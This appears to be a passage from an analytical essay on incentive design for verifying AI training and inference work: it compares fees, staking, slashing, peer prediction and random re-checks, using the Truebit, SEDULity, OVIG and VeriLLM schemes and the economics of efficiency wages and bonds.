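Sheng and colleagues tested this on an Ethereum test network, with ten operators watching two rollups. The software added very little computing, partly because it recorded the intermediate states of only one block in each reporting period. The proof therefore covered much less than all of a watchtower's assigned work. Claiming a bounty used about as much blockchain capacity as a token swap. They put the minimum bounty at three cents for each batch of transactions and an average Ethereum transaction at about $3, so the fee for claiming a bounty could exceed the bounty itself. The fee would matter less for training checks, since the bounty for a $100 check would be at least $500.

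Replay schemes would need changes before they could use attention tests, because they usually give verifiers the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' protocol, the trainer supplies both the opening and closing checkpoints of each stage selected for checking, so a lazy verifier could hash the closing checkpoint without replaying anything. To prevent this, the trainer could withhold the closing checkpoint until the verifiers had responded, or the test could use values from the middle of the stage, much as Proof of Diligence uses intermediate states.

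### Comparing the verifiers' reports

If a verifier reports one kind of flag and the trainer's list gives the other, the payer can't tell from this alone who is wrong. Zhao and colleagues settle the disagreement by vote, accepting a label if at least three of the five verifiers report it. Verifiers who reported a different label pay the penalty, and the trainer fails if its own label differs from the accepted one. SEDULity uses the same flags, as Zhao and colleagues note, but relies on its alarms instead of a vote.

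Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, work out more generally how to pay verifiers when nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Economists call this peer prediction, and use it for tasks such as peer grading. A fixed table gives each verifier a score for every combination of its own report and another verifier's, and its pay is the average of its scores against all the others. The table has to satisfy three conditions:

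- A verifier who checks and reports what it saw earns more than the check cost.
- A verifier who checks and reports anything else loses money.
- A verifier who reports without checking loses money.

Each condition is a set of linear inequalities, so standard software can look for a table that satisfies them all. Zhao, Chen and Zhou prove that such a table exists for two verifiers if what each verifier sees changes what it expects the other to have seen, and if honest work never looks like cheating. The same table then works for any larger number of verifiers.

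Comparing verifiers' reports can't replace flags, however, because without flags, a verifier who approves an honest run without checking it still agrees with everyone who did check. Flags give verifiers something to agree on that they couldn't have assumed.

The method also works only if most of the other verifiers are checking. The limit on dishonest verifiers in *It Takes Two* is δ(n − 1)/2N, where n is the number of verifiers, δ is the smallest margin by which honesty pays and N is the largest payment or penalty in the table. If the margin is a fifth of the largest payment, a group of eleven can tolerate only one dishonest verifier. Raising the penalties without widening the margin lowers the limit, because a dishonest verifier can then reduce an honest one's pay by more. This is a problem for schemes that rely on slashing large stakes.

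Comparing verifiers' reports can even reward laziness when nobody checks. Under Zhao and colleagues' rules for the vote, if all five verifiers report the first kind of flag for every stage, each receives the full reward of 12.5 stage costs for no work, almost ten times the profit from honest checking. A verifier who instead reported a normal stage correctly would pay the penalty. Zhao and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that at most two of the five are dishonest. A payer would soon notice that honest trainers kept failing, and could refuse to pay for flags that weren't on the trainer's list. But a dishonest trainer could then cheat honest verifiers out of their rewards by listing the wrong flags. Verifiers might also agree in advance to be lazy, and Proof of Diligence has the same collusion problem.

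### Repeating the verifiers' work

The payer could also redo some of the checks. Repeating one task in twenty would add an average of $5 to the cost of a $100 task, and could give a 5% chance of detecting a skipped check. That is ten times the chance with planted errors in the example above, but far below the 89% for flags.

Comparing verdicts isn't enough, though, because a verifier who skips the check and reports "success" will be right whenever the run was honest. The verifier has to submit something it could only have produced by replaying the training, such as a hash of its own final checkpoint, before it knows whether anyone will repeat the task.

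Someone also has to do the second check properly. A customer or a regulator could do it in-house, since it would need to repeat only a small sample. Proof of Diligence leaves it to the other watchtowers, which have already done the same computation and can test a rival's claim with little extra work. A successful challenger earns more than a check costs, and the false claimant loses its whole stake.

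Zhao and colleagues criticize Proof of Sampling, an earlier protocol that relies on random challenges. They argue that its challenges are too rare to catch much cheating, so it has to require large stakes from verifiers.

### When honest results differ between chips

Attention tests don't work if honest verifiers' results differ even slightly from the trainer's. If an honest verifier's chip rounds differently, for example, it gets an unrelated hash. With a 1% threshold, the verifier would then respond when it shouldn't in about 1% of tasks, and fail to respond when it should in about another 1%. A lazy verifier who never responded would be wrong in only 1% of tasks, so the honest verifier would be penalized about twice as often. At $10,000 per penalty, the honest verifier would lose an average of $198 a task, which is more than its whole fee.

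Rounding the parameters before hashing them doesn't solve this. Among billions of parameters, some will almost certainly lie so close to a rounding boundary that two chips round them differently. Attention tests, including Proof of Diligence, therefore need results that match to the last bit. Verde's software library can produce such results, but it makes training much slower.

Flags don't need as exact a check, because a verifier only has to tell which of three seeds the trainer used. Zhao and colleagues designed their protocol for exact matches, and mention only in a footnote that differences between machines could be handled with high precision and a small tolerance. But different seeds put different data into each batch, which should change the gradients by much more than rounding does, so a gradient comparison like OVIG's should be able to distinguish the seeds. A looser check, like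 the one that let an unfinished stage pass in SciCheck, might miss the difference, and an honest verifier would then pay a penalty for reporting a flag as normal.

Honest verifiers could still make a profit with occasional false rejections. Suppose a correct replay fails 1.1% of the time, the worst rate in OVIG's tests with the safety factor. In the example with 20% flags, the honest verifier's profit would fall from 1.3 stage costs to about 1.0. An honest trainer would rarely suffer, because three of the five verifiers would have to err on the same stage. That becomes more likely if they all use the same type of chip, since their errors would tend to coincide.

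Peer prediction can still work when noise hides a flag, as long as the payer knows roughly how often this happens. It works less well when noise makes honest work look like cheating. If 1.1% of honest stages fail a replay and trainers fake one stage in a thousand, only about one failure in twelve comes from a faked stage. A verifier paid for agreeing with the others will therefore earn more by reporting success even when it sees a failure.

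When an auditor repeats a check, a lazy verifier could escape detection by copying the trainer's closing checkpoint, altering a few of the last digits and submitting the result as its own. An auditor with a different type of chip would find the differences small enough to accept. The auditor therefore needs the same type of chip and the same software as the verifier, so that an honest result should match exactly. Planted errors avoid this problem if they are well outside the tolerance.

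## What does a fixed fee per task achieve?

A fixed fee deters skipping only if the payer withholds it from a verifier who gets caught. Suppose the payer does so and the verifier expects no more work. An honest check earns f − C. A verifier who skips it keeps the fee unless somebody finds out, so skipping earns (1 − q)f on average. Honesty pays at least as well when

qf ≥ C.

In the running example, the fee f is $125 and the cost C of a check is $100, so the payer has to catch at least 80% of skipped checks. Raising the fee to $150, which doubles the verifier's margin to $50, lowers that only to 67%.

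Of the detection methods described so far, only flags, with an 89% chance of detection, come close to what a fixed fee requires. But they raise the cost of an honest check to $120, so a $125 fee would require a 96% chance of detection. With flags, the payer would have to offer about $134 and withhold all of it for a single wrong label. The other methods would require fees in the thousands of dollars.

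### Future work as a deterrent

A verifier who expects more tasks has more to lose. Suppose that the payer never again hires a verifier it has caught. Let d be the value today of a dollar of profit on the next task, allowing for both the wait and the chance that the task never comes. An honest verifier's expected profit, from the current task onwards, is

V = (f − C) / (1 − d).

If it checks this time, it earns f − C now and keeps future work worth dV. If it skips, it gets both the fee and the future work, but only with probability 1 − q. Checking is therefore at least as good when

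q(f + dV) ≥ C.

If d is 0.99, V is $2,500 and the verifier risks $2,600 each time it skips. The required detection chance then falls from 80% to about 3.8%. At 40 tasks a year and a 5% cost of capital, d is 0.99 for a verifier who expects the work to last a little under three years.

The table compares, with and without future work, the lowest fee that makes honesty worthwhile. A check costs $120 with flags and $100 without.

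| Detection method | q | Fee without future work | Fee with d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in 20% of ten stages | 89% | $134 | $120 |
| Repeating one task in 20 | 5% | $2,000 | $119 |
| Attention test with a 1% threshold | 1% | $10,000 | $199 |
| Planted errors in one run in 200 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $299 |

A payer that repeats tasks itself can repeat fewer of them if it pays a higher fee. If each repeat costs $100, the cheapest combination at d = 0.99 is to repeat one task in ten and pay a fee of $109, for a total of $119 a task. This is more than the $100 a task it would cost the payer to do every check itself, but the payer needs only a tenth of the computing capacity and gets a verdict from somebody independent.

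These figures are fragile in several ways:

- **Thin margins.** At a fee of $105, the future work is worth only $500 and the required detection chance rises to 17%.
- **Standby cost.** The verifier's $500 a year comes to $12.50 a task. If a dismissed verifier can stop paying it, it loses less by being dismissed, and a $125 fee requires a detection chance of 7.3%.
- **False accusations.** If the payer wrongly dismisses an honest verifier after 1% of tasks, the job is worth less and honesty offers less protection. Ignoring the standby cost, the required chance is then 8.7%.
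- **Unusually large tasks.** A single task ten times the normal size, with ten times the fee, requires a chance of 27%, because the temptation has grown but the future work hasn't.
- **A known last task.** The verifier has no future work to lose, so the requirement goes back to 80%.

### Efficiency wages

Economists call pay above the going rate an efficiency wage when its purpose is to make workers value their jobs. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out what happens when every employer does this. Leaving out unemployment benefit, the wage w that prevents shirking must satisfy

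w ≥ e + (e/q)(b/u + r),

where e is the cost of effort, q is the rate at which employers catch shirkers, b is the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, u is the unemployment rate and r is the interest rate. As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit, because a dismissed worker can walk straight into another job.

For verifiers, unemployment means qualified firms waiting for work. The payer will see these firms and may conclude that it is paying too much. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the unemployed would work for less, but employers can't believe their promises to work hard at the lower wage. A payer who cuts the fee to what the waiting firms would accept removes the verifiers' reason to check. Competing networks also weaken the threat of dismissal, since a verifier dismissed by one can join another.

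The threat of losing future income doesn't deter anonymous verifiers who can return at once under a new name. A verifier who is caught loses only the current fee, so the payer again needs to catch 80% of skipped checks. If returning takes as long as ten tasks, or three months in the running example, the payer needs to catch only 28% of them.

The payer could make it expensive to start again under a new name by giving every newcomer unpaid trial tasks whose answers it already knows. If it catches 5% of skipped checks on later tasks, the trial would have to cost a newcomer at least $1,875, or about 19 tasks. At a margin of $25 per task, an honest newcomer would need nearly two years to earn that back. The payer could also keep the threat credible by checking legal identities or requiring a bond.

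### Paying the same for either verdict

Paying the verifier the same $125 whether the run passes or fails removes two temptations. If it received the fee only when the run passed, it would lose the money by reporting a fake it found while replaying the stages. If it received the fee only when it found a fault, it would gain by accusing honest trainers.

*SEDULity* follows this rule for its basic payment, which compensates verifiers for their costs whether or not the trainer's work is valid. The customer locks up the money for both trainer and verifiers before the work begins. A payer who could instead withhold the fee at will would save money by accusing the verifier of skipping the check. Shapiro and Stiglitz raise the same objection to bonds that an employer can keep. *SEDULity* also pays a bonus for naming flags correctly, but the bonus depends on the report's accuracy, not on which verdict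 it gives.

OVIG, by Su and colleagues, requires the trainer's penalty for a failed run to be at least the committee's fee, so the penalty can cover that fee when the customer withholds the trainer's reward. But the fee only has to match the committee's costs. At that minimum, committee members have no profitable future work to lose, so skipping a check is more profitable than doing it unless the payer catches every skipped check. OVIG relies instead on the assumption that a majority is honest.

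Designers can easily break the rule by accident. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking the outputs of neural networks, describes committee pay as fixed whatever the outcome. But its formulas for random audits give each member a user-funded fee if the committee clears the accused party and a share of that party's forfeited deposit if it convicts. Suppose five members would each receive $125 for clearing a trainer, or split half of a $10,000 penalty equally for convicting. Each would then receive $1,000 for a conviction, so a self-interested majority would earn more by convicting everyone. The two payments would be equal if the committee's share of the penalty were 6.25%.

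Equal fees may still favour one verdict if the verdicts require different amounts of work. A verifier who reports a bad stage might have to supply evidence, answer a challenge or replay the stage again. Unless the payer covers these costs separately, approving the run is cheaper for the verifier.

### Steady pay or rare prizes

Truebit's original design paid verifiers almost entirely through jackpots for finding forced errors. Teutsch and Reitwießner planned one forced error per thousand tasks, so the jackpot would have to be $100,000 to cover checks that cost $100 each. The verifier in the running example checks 40 tasks a year and would find a forced error about once in 25 years. It would spend $4,500 a year on checks and standby, with a 96% chance of earning nothing in any given year and a 67% chance of earning nothing over ten years.

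A firm that did 4,000 tasks a year would expect four jackpots and have less than a 2% chance of a year without one. The firm and the small verifier earn the same on average per task, but the small verifier could run out of money before it wins a jackpot. It could join a pool that shares the winnings, but would lose some independence.

The size of the prize was also hard to predict. To stop one verifier from claiming several shares under different names, Truebit halved the total jackpot for each additional challenger. One challenger would receive $100,000, two would receive $25,000 each, and three would receive about $8,300 each. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe how an attacker could drive other verifiers away by finding a forced error and challenging it under a hundred names. The jackpot would shrink to almost nothing, and verifiers who had done the work would give up. They suggest that verifiers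 defend against this by choosing tasks at random and staying as long as fees and the flow of tasks can support them. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019), a later paper on Truebit, discusses linear payouts as an alternative to the halving rule.

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that checking would cost customers five to fifty times as much as the task itself. They suggested that verifiers might need more pay per unit of computing than the people who did the original work, because their income would be irregular.

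Koch and Reitwießner (2018) later proposed a replacement without jackpots or forced errors in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*. The system would randomly choose two or more workers from a pool of candidates who had posted deposits, and each would do the whole computation. If their answers differed, a step-by-step dispute would find out who was wrong. Everyone whose answer survived would receive the same fixed payment. Outsiders could still challenge an answer for a share of the losers' deposits.

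To keep workers from sharing one computation, the scheme would have each worker combine a secret with a record of every intermediate state, hash the results into a Merkle tree and publish one randomly selected entry. A partner given only the finished answer couldn't produce that entry, and a worker who shared the secret would let the partner claim half of the worker's deposit.

If an attacker controls a sixth of the pool, its chance of filling both places is below 3%, and its chance of filling every place in a group of three is below 0.5%. Koch and Reitwießner therefore argue that three workers give about the same security as seven in the original design.

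Koch and Reitwießner also expect less pooling. They cite prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, for the claim that people usually prefer a reliable income to a higher but riskier one. This argument is weaker than the one about cash flow, which doesn't depend on psychology. Under prospect theory, people also overrate small chances, which would make jackpots attractive. Koch and Reitwießner concede that any pools that do form could be more dangerous under their design, since members would have less reason to check each other's answers, and they leave the choice between the designs to experience.

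Running a large training job two or three times would be too expensive for most customers. The payment rule could still work if two or more verifiers replayed the same sampled stages for equal fees. But their hashes would have to match exactly, so they would need identical chips or software like Verde's.

### Setting the fee

If every task pays the same fee, verifiers have an incentive to pick the easy ones. At a fee of $125, a verifier earns $75 on a task that costs $50 to check but loses $75 on one that costs $200, unless they skip the check. Teutsch and Reitwießner recognized this problem and scaled Truebit's jackpots to the amount of computation.

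Truebit also set a minimum price for the original work. Without one, a dishonest customer who wanted a false result accepted could post a difficult task for a tiny reward, so that nobody else bothered with it, and then supply the false answer under another name. The minimum depended on the market price of computing, which Truebit planned to update by hand at first because it paid in a volatile cryptocurrency.

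Training makes it easier to scale the fee to the work. The declared run fixes the number of steps and the size of the model, so the payer can estimate the computation in each stage before anyone bids. A sensible fee would have one part for downloading the checkpoints and another for each replayed step. But the payer doesn't know how much each verifier pays for its chips.

The payer could post a price and adjust it, or ask for bids. *On Ethereum Prover Market Design* (maryam and mike, 2025) compares the two for suppliers of cryptographic proofs. The payer can adjust a posted price only in response to how many suppliers delivered in the past, while bids reveal what the current job costs. maryam and mike consider bids most useful when costs vary a lot from job to job. This variation matters less if the payer can already estimate how much computation a job needs.

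*Prooφ* (2024) uses an auction for the same kind of work. Each chosen supplier receives the lowest price bid by a supplier that was not chosen. A supplier's bid then affects whether it is chosen but not how much it receives, so suppliers have no reason to overstate their costs.

This works for proofs because a buyer can check them with almost no effort. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains*. In their recommended design, the buyer picks one supplier at random and asks several backups to do the work with some probability. The worst-case cost exceeds the lowest possible by at most the price of one proof, but the buyer must be able to tell whether it has received a valid proof.

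A verdict on a training run is not so easy to check, and an auction for verdicts would favour lazy verifiers. Honest verifiers can't bid below $100. A lazy one has almost no costs, so if it risks only the fee, it profits at any price unless the payer is certain to catch it. Six lazy verifiers bidding $5 each would fill a committee of five under *Prooφ*'s rule, and the payer would get five worthless verdicts for $25. A posted price that falls whenever plenty of verifiers accept it would also come to favour lazy verifiers. Even if every bidder meant to be honest, competition would push the fee towards C and remove the future profits that keep them honest.

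Auctions also tend to concentrate the work. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, warn that if the lowest bidder always wins, the others leave the market or merge with it, and it can then raise its price. They propose dividing the work in proportion to b^(−α), where b is a supplier's bid and α controls how strongly low bids are favoured. With α at 4, verifiers bidding $100 and $125 would get 71% and 29% of the tasks. If each supplier is paid its own bid for its share of the work, a supplier that never bids below its cost can't lose money. They calculate that with 16 suppliers whose costs differ by at most a factor of two, dividing the work this way costs at most 40% more in total than giving it all to the cheapest.

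The weakness is that a verifier can get more work by entering under false names. If two verifiers bid the same amount, each gets half the work, but if one of them enters under two names, it gets two-thirds. In another design by Garimidi and colleagues, verifiers compete for shares of a fixed budget. This removes the advantage of false names, but participants can lose money.

For verification, a posted fee with a margin above cost looks safer than an auction. The payer would assign tasks at random among identified verifiers who accept the fee. A payer who repeats some tasks can estimate C from its own bills, and it shouldn't wait for verifiers to leave before raising the fee. If it pays $125 and repeats one task in ten, skipping becomes profitable once the cost of a check rises by 15%, ignoring standby costs. Honest work doesn't lose money until the cost has risen by 25%, so between those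 two points verifiers will keep accepting tasks but have no financial reason to do them.

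## What does tying pay to staked capital add?

The threat of losing future work keeps a verifier honest only if that work is profitable. The payer therefore has to pay more than the check costs, and any rise in costs weakens the threat. A stake gives the verifier something to lose even if the work earns no profit.

Suppose that when the payer proves a verifier skipped a check, it withholds the fee and also takes an amount s from the stake. Skipping then earns (1 − q)f − qs on average, so checking is at least as good when

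q(f + s) ≥ C.

In the running example, a verifier with no stake and no future work needs to face an 80% chance of detection. If the payer slashes a tenth of the $10,000 stake, the required chance falls to 8.9%. If it slashes the whole stake, 1% is enough. These figures apply to the verifier's last task as well as its first.

The table gives the smallest slash that makes honesty worthwhile at a $125 fee. As before, a check costs $120 with flags and $100 without.

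| Detection method | q | Smallest slash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in 20% of ten stages | 89% | about $10 |
| Repeating one task in 20 | 5% | $1,875 |
| Attention test with a 1% threshold | 1% | $9,875 |
| Planted errors in one run in 200 | 0.5% | $19,875 |

If the payer repeats one task in 20, deterring a verifier from skipping work takes either a $1,875 stake or unpaid trial tasks that cost a newcomer $1,875. An honest verifier gets its stake back when it leaves, but a newcomer never recovers the cost of the trial tasks. While the stake is held, the verifier loses about $94 a year in returns.

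The full $10,000 stake costs $500 a year, or $12.50 a task. Standby costs add another $12.50 a task, so the $125 fee exactly covers an honest verifier's costs. The payer can spend less by using a smaller stake and repeating tasks more often. If each repeat costs the payer $100, the cheapest combination is a stake of about $2,700 and a repeat of one task in 28. Ignoring standby costs, this costs $107 a task, against $119 for the cheapest arrangement that relies on future work.

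A stake also makes it expensive to come back under a new name. Zhao and colleagues' voting rule and OVIG's both count verifiers. In *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, Li and Dahmani (2023) prove that anyone who can create enough names can satisfy any rule that only counts names, and they conclude that an open network has to tie admission to something scarce, such as a stake.

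For slashing, q has to be the chance of proving a fault, which may be lower than the chance of noticing one. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken 2017) describes an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia that raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. The share of spending that went missing fell only from about 28% to 19%. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly breaches of procedure, which are weak grounds for punishment. A payer who suspects a verifier of laziness but can't prove it has similarly weak grounds for slashing.

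### The return a verifier needs

Now suppose the payer offers no fee and instead pays a yearly return, y, on the stake. Before the cost of capital, an honest verifier that does n tasks a year earns yS − nC − F, and a lazy one earns yS − F. The lazy verifier earns nC more, or $4,000 a year in the running example, and raising y doesn't change this because both receive the increase. Without a penalty, the verifier has no reason to check or even to send a verdict, so the payer has to penalise silence as well.

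Slashing gives verifiers a reason to check, but there is no longer a fee to withhold, so the condition becomes qs ≥ C. The payer needs to catch at least 1% of skipped checks if it slashes the whole stake, and at least 10% if it slashes a tenth of it.

Dismissing a lazy verifier and giving back its stake doesn't deter skipped checks if the return on the stake only just covers the cost of honest work. The payer could instead hold the return until the end of the year and cancel it for any verifier caught skipping checks, so that the amount at risk builds up gradually. At a 50% return, the verifier in the running example accrues $125 a task, so the payer would have to catch 80% of skipped checks on the year's first task but only 2% on the fortieth. *Workers' Trust Funds and Wage Profiles* (1989) argues similarly that a large enough upfront bond stops employees from shirking, but that deferred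 pay isn't a perfect substitute.

To attract an honest verifier, the return has to cover the capital cost, the checks and the standby cost:

y ≥ r + (nC + F)/S.

In the running example, this is 5% + $4,500/$10,000, or 50% a year. Five percentage points pay for the use of the capital and the other 45 pay for work, although the payer calculates that part as a percentage of the stake too.

The required return therefore depends heavily on the size of the stake. A verifier with $100,000 at stake and the same 40 tasks needs a return of only 9.5%. If the payer offers everyone 50%, this verifier receives $50,000 for work and capital that cost it $9,500. If the payer offers everyone 9.5%, the verifier with $10,000 at stake receives $950 and can't cover its costs.

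The network could reduce the difference by assigning tasks in proportion to stake. If every $10,000 of stake brought 40 tasks, checking would cost every verifier 40% of its stake a year, and only the standby cost would favour the larger ones. But the return would then amount to a fee per task, and verifiers that skipped the checks would still receive it. Proof of Diligence's lottery avoids paying them, because only verifiers that did the computation can win.

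### Do large payments make a stake unnecessary?

Mamageishvili and Felten's attention test must satisfy a participation condition as well as the honesty condition. Here P is the chance that a task requires a report, p the payment for a correct report, c the cost of sending it and L the stake a verifier loses if it fails to send a required report. The capital cost r is now the return forgone over a single task, 0.125% in the running example.

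As before, honesty pays when

P > C / (p − c + L).

An honest verifier's average profit, P(p − c) − C, also has to exceed what its stake could earn elsewhere, which requires

P > (C + rL) / (p − c).

A larger stake makes honesty easier to achieve but participation more expensive. Suppose a report pays $1,000 and costs nothing to send. With a $10,000 stake, honesty requires reports on only 0.9% of tasks, but participation requires them on 11.25%, so the payer spends an average of $112.50 a task. Without a stake, both conditions require 10%, and the payer spends $100.

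The participation condition is always at least as strict as the honesty condition, because all the pay depends on doing the check. Pay that makes the work worthwhile is also enough to deter verifiers from skipping it. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore find that cost is lowest with no stake. The average cost per task is then Cp/(p − c), which falls towards C as single payments become larger and rarer.

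Very large but infrequent payments save little for training. If sending a report costs $3, the payer could require one on every task and pay $103 for each. Paying $1,000 for a tenth as many reports would reduce the average per task only to about $100.30. The saving matters more in Mamageishvili and Felten's rollup example, where a check costs $1. If reporting still costs $3, infrequent payments could reduce the average from $4 to little more than $1.

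In practice, though, a network can't pay out arbitrarily large sums at once. If it requires reports on only 1% of tasks, each report has to pay about $10,000, and a verifier with 40 tasks a year has a 67% chance of earning nothing that year. The payer could instead pay $112.50 for every task and require a $10,000 stake, which the verifier would lose if it missed a required report. A 1% risk of losing $10,000 gives the same $100 incentive as a 1% chance of earning it. The stake adds $12.50 to the cost of each task, but the verifier gets a steady income.

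The zero-stake result also has a loophole, because it compares an honest verifier only with one that never reports. With nothing at stake, a lazy verifier could send a report on every task and collect the payment whenever a report was due. Unless the report proves that the verifier knows the result, the payer still needs to penalise unnecessary reports. With reports due on 10% of tasks, a stake of about $111 would be enough and would cost only 14 cents a task.

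### Becker and Stigler's bond

The idea of a bond for people who enforce rules is much older than blockchains. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, were concerned with enforcers who take bribes. In Olken's version of their model, a dishonest enforcer gains a bribe b if nobody catches it, and loses its job if somebody does. To keep it honest, the wage has to exceed what the enforcer could earn elsewhere by

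b(1 − q)/q.

With a bribe of $100 and a 1% chance of detection, the premium is $9,900. This keeps enforcers honest, but it also makes them much better paid than people in similar jobs. To offset this, Becker and Stigler proposed that enforcers post a bond when they start. They would receive the income from the bond while they served and get the bond back if they left with a clean record.

This resembles a stake that earns a return, but the income from the bond only compensates enforcers for tying up their money. They also receive an ordinary wage for the work. Verifiers paid this way would get 5% annual interest on the $10,000 stake and a fee of $112.50 for each task. That differs from paying a 50% annual return on the stake and no fee, although both schemes would cost the payer $5,000 in a year with 40 tasks.

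The difference appears when the number of tasks changes. The table shows an honest verifier's yearly profit after standby and capital costs.

| Tasks in the year | $125 bonded fee | 50% return, no fee | 5% interest and $112.50 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −$500 | $2,000 | −$250 |
| 40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 80 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | $500 |

In a year with 80 tasks, a verifier on the 50% return loses $4,000 if it does all the checks but makes $4,000 if it does none and nobody catches it.

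Taken to its extreme, Becker and Stigler's argument implies that the payer can make detection as rare as it likes, and save almost all the cost of auditing, if it makes the bond large enough. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, derive the same result for ordinary employers. In their basic model, a firm should spend nothing on monitoring, pay the going wage and require a bond at least equal to the gain from shirking divided by the chance of catching it.

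In practice, firms rely more on supervision than on bonds. Dickens and colleagues found that about 7% of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, while explicit bonds were rare. Workers' lack of cash can't fully explain this, because firms could at least require new employees to post whatever cash they had. However, Xu found in *CEO Bonding* that about a tenth of the Chinese corporations studied required performance bonds from executives, and that the bonds were large compared with the executives' cash pay.

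One obstacle is that an employer may seize an honest worker's bond, as Shapiro and Stiglitz noted. Olken raises the same problem for governments, which could sell a job for a high entry fee and then fire the buyer without cause. Dickens and colleagues point out that giving forfeited bonds to charity doesn't solve the problem, because the employer can still threaten to forfeit a worker's bond unless the worker accepts lower pay. They doubt that this problem constrains most employers, and think that damage to morale and legal limits on penalty clauses better explain why bonds are rare.

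The objection seems stronger for verifiers. A network with public slashing rules leaves the payer little discretion if anyone can check the evidence. But a payer who repeats tasks in private and decides for itself whether the results match could bargain the fee down by threatening to slash a $10,000 stake. Destroying slashed money would stop the payer from profiting directly, but the payer could still make the threat. The verifier would be safer if somebody else held the stake and had to see the evidence before releasing it.

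### Repeated offences under partial slashing

Many networks take only part of the stake for each offence. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that taking only part weakens deterrence when one stake backs a long series of tasks. They study networks that sell answers from AI models, where providers pledge capital that may already be securing Ethereum (restaking). A provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper model, so the network re-runs a random sample of its answers to catch this.

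A lazy verifier's choice has the same structure, with the cost of a check, C, in place of the saving from a cheaper model. Let φ be the share of the remaining stake that the network takes for each proven offence. For a single task, with no fee to withhold, honesty pays if qφS ≥ C. But each slash reduces the stake still at risk. A verifier that always skips the check has an expected stake of S(1 − qφ)^t after t tasks, but still saves C on each one.

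Let d again be today's value of a dollar received on the next task. Over an unlimited series of tasks, skipping saves C/(1 − d) and costs qφS/(1 − d + dqφ) in expected penalties. For honesty to be at least as good,

qφS ≥ C(1 + dqφ/(1 − d)).

Suppose the payer catches 10% of skipped checks and slashes 10% of the remaining stake each time. The $10,000 stake exactly satisfies the condition for a single task. But if d is 0.99, the verifier gains about $4,975 by skipping every check, and the payer would have to require a stake of $19,900 to prevent this. Expelling verifiers whose stakes fall below a minimum helps little if it takes many slashes to reach that minimum.

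Shang and colleagues calculate that, with d at 0.95, cheating would raise a provider's income by 5.4% to 8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% on *VeriLLM* and 1.5% to 2.5% on Sertn. These figures look too high. For Sertn, the team assumes a 0.5% chance of an audit, a 10% slash and a saving of 15% to 25% of the reward for an answer. With those values, their formula gives a gain of only 0.14% to 0.24%.

The published Sertn range would require a stake of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 times the reward, but a stake that large would make cheating unprofitable. The broader conclusion has the same problem. With their settings for EigenAI, a stake of about 130 times the reward is enough to deter cheating, and they put real stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward. The gap is therefore a danger for a payer who sets the stake close to the minimum for a single task, as in the example above, but probably not for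 these three services.

Their discount factor also seems too low, which understates the problem. They use values of 0.92 to 0.98 a day, but they estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of providers leave each day and that locking up capital costs at most 0.02% a day, which together imply about 0.985 to 0.995. That range would mean an average stay of two to six months, which fits their remark that providers typically stay for several months. With the EigenAI settings, it raises the extra stake needed because of repeated offences from 2–10% to 13–40%.

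Shang and colleagues propose that the network audit a provider more often after suspicious behaviour, slash a larger share of its stake if its record is poor, and keep the stake at risk for a time after the provider asks to leave. In simulations with deliberately weak basic penalties, combining these changes cut the profits of the strongest cheating strategies by 31% to 54%, but the strategies remained profitable. With a basic slash of 20%, cheating and then leaving roughly broke even, and cheating at the best steady rate still gained 2.9%. That gain disappeared when the basic slash was 30%.

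The same delay before withdrawal makes sense for verifiers, since a stake is no deterrent if its owner can remove it before anyone repeats the task. *VeriLLM* also imposes a fixed waiting period. If the payer needed 60 days to finish repeating tasks, the delay would cost a departing verifier about $82 on a $10,000 stake. However, Shang and colleagues release the stake gradually during the delay, so if the payer proves a fault halfway through, only half the stake is still at risk.

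Suspicion scores are harder to apply to verifiers. For providers, the scores draw on unusual answers, changes in response times and disagreements with other providers. A lazy verifier that approves an honest run without checking it agrees with everyone who did check, so disagreements wouldn't expose it. It might reveal itself by returning a verdict faster than it could have replayed the stages, but it could avoid this by waiting. Wrong labels for flags would be better evidence.

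A payer could close the gap more simply by making a slashed verifier restore its stake before getting another task. Dismissing the verifier after the first proven skip would also work, even if the payer returned most of the stake, because the reduced stake would never back another task. Doing neither is especially risky when pay is a return on stake. After a 10% slash, a 50% return pays $4,500 a year, which no longer covers the cost of honest work. An honest verifier slashed by mistake would leave, while a lazy one would stay because it would still make $3,550 a year.

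Taking the whole stake also closes the gap. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, this penalty made every cheating strategy they tried lose heavily. They explain that networks still prefer to take only part of the stake because an audit can wrongly find fault with honest work.

### Slashing an honest verifier

Because of rounding differences, a payer may accuse a verifier that did everything right. *VeriLLM* slashes verifiers when sampled values from the computation contradict their verdicts, and describes these comparisons as "unavoidably noisy". Let e be the chance that the payer wrongly penalises an honest verifier on a given task. The honesty condition becomes

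(q − e)(f + s) ≥ C.

If honest verifiers are penalised as often as lazy ones, no stake is large enough. Even when e is much smaller than q, an honest verifier loses e(f + s) per task on average, and the payer has to raise the fee to cover this.

Suppose the payer repeats one task in 20 and compares all ten stages with the verifier's results. The worst false rejection rate in OVIG's tests with the safety factor was 1.1%. If each stage had that rate, an honest verifier would fail about 10.5% of these repeats, so the payer would wrongly penalise it on about 0.5% of all tasks. If each failure cost the verifier its fee and its whole stake, the average loss would be $53 a task. At 40 tasks a year, the verifier would lose its stake about once every five years, and each loss would equal two years of revenue.

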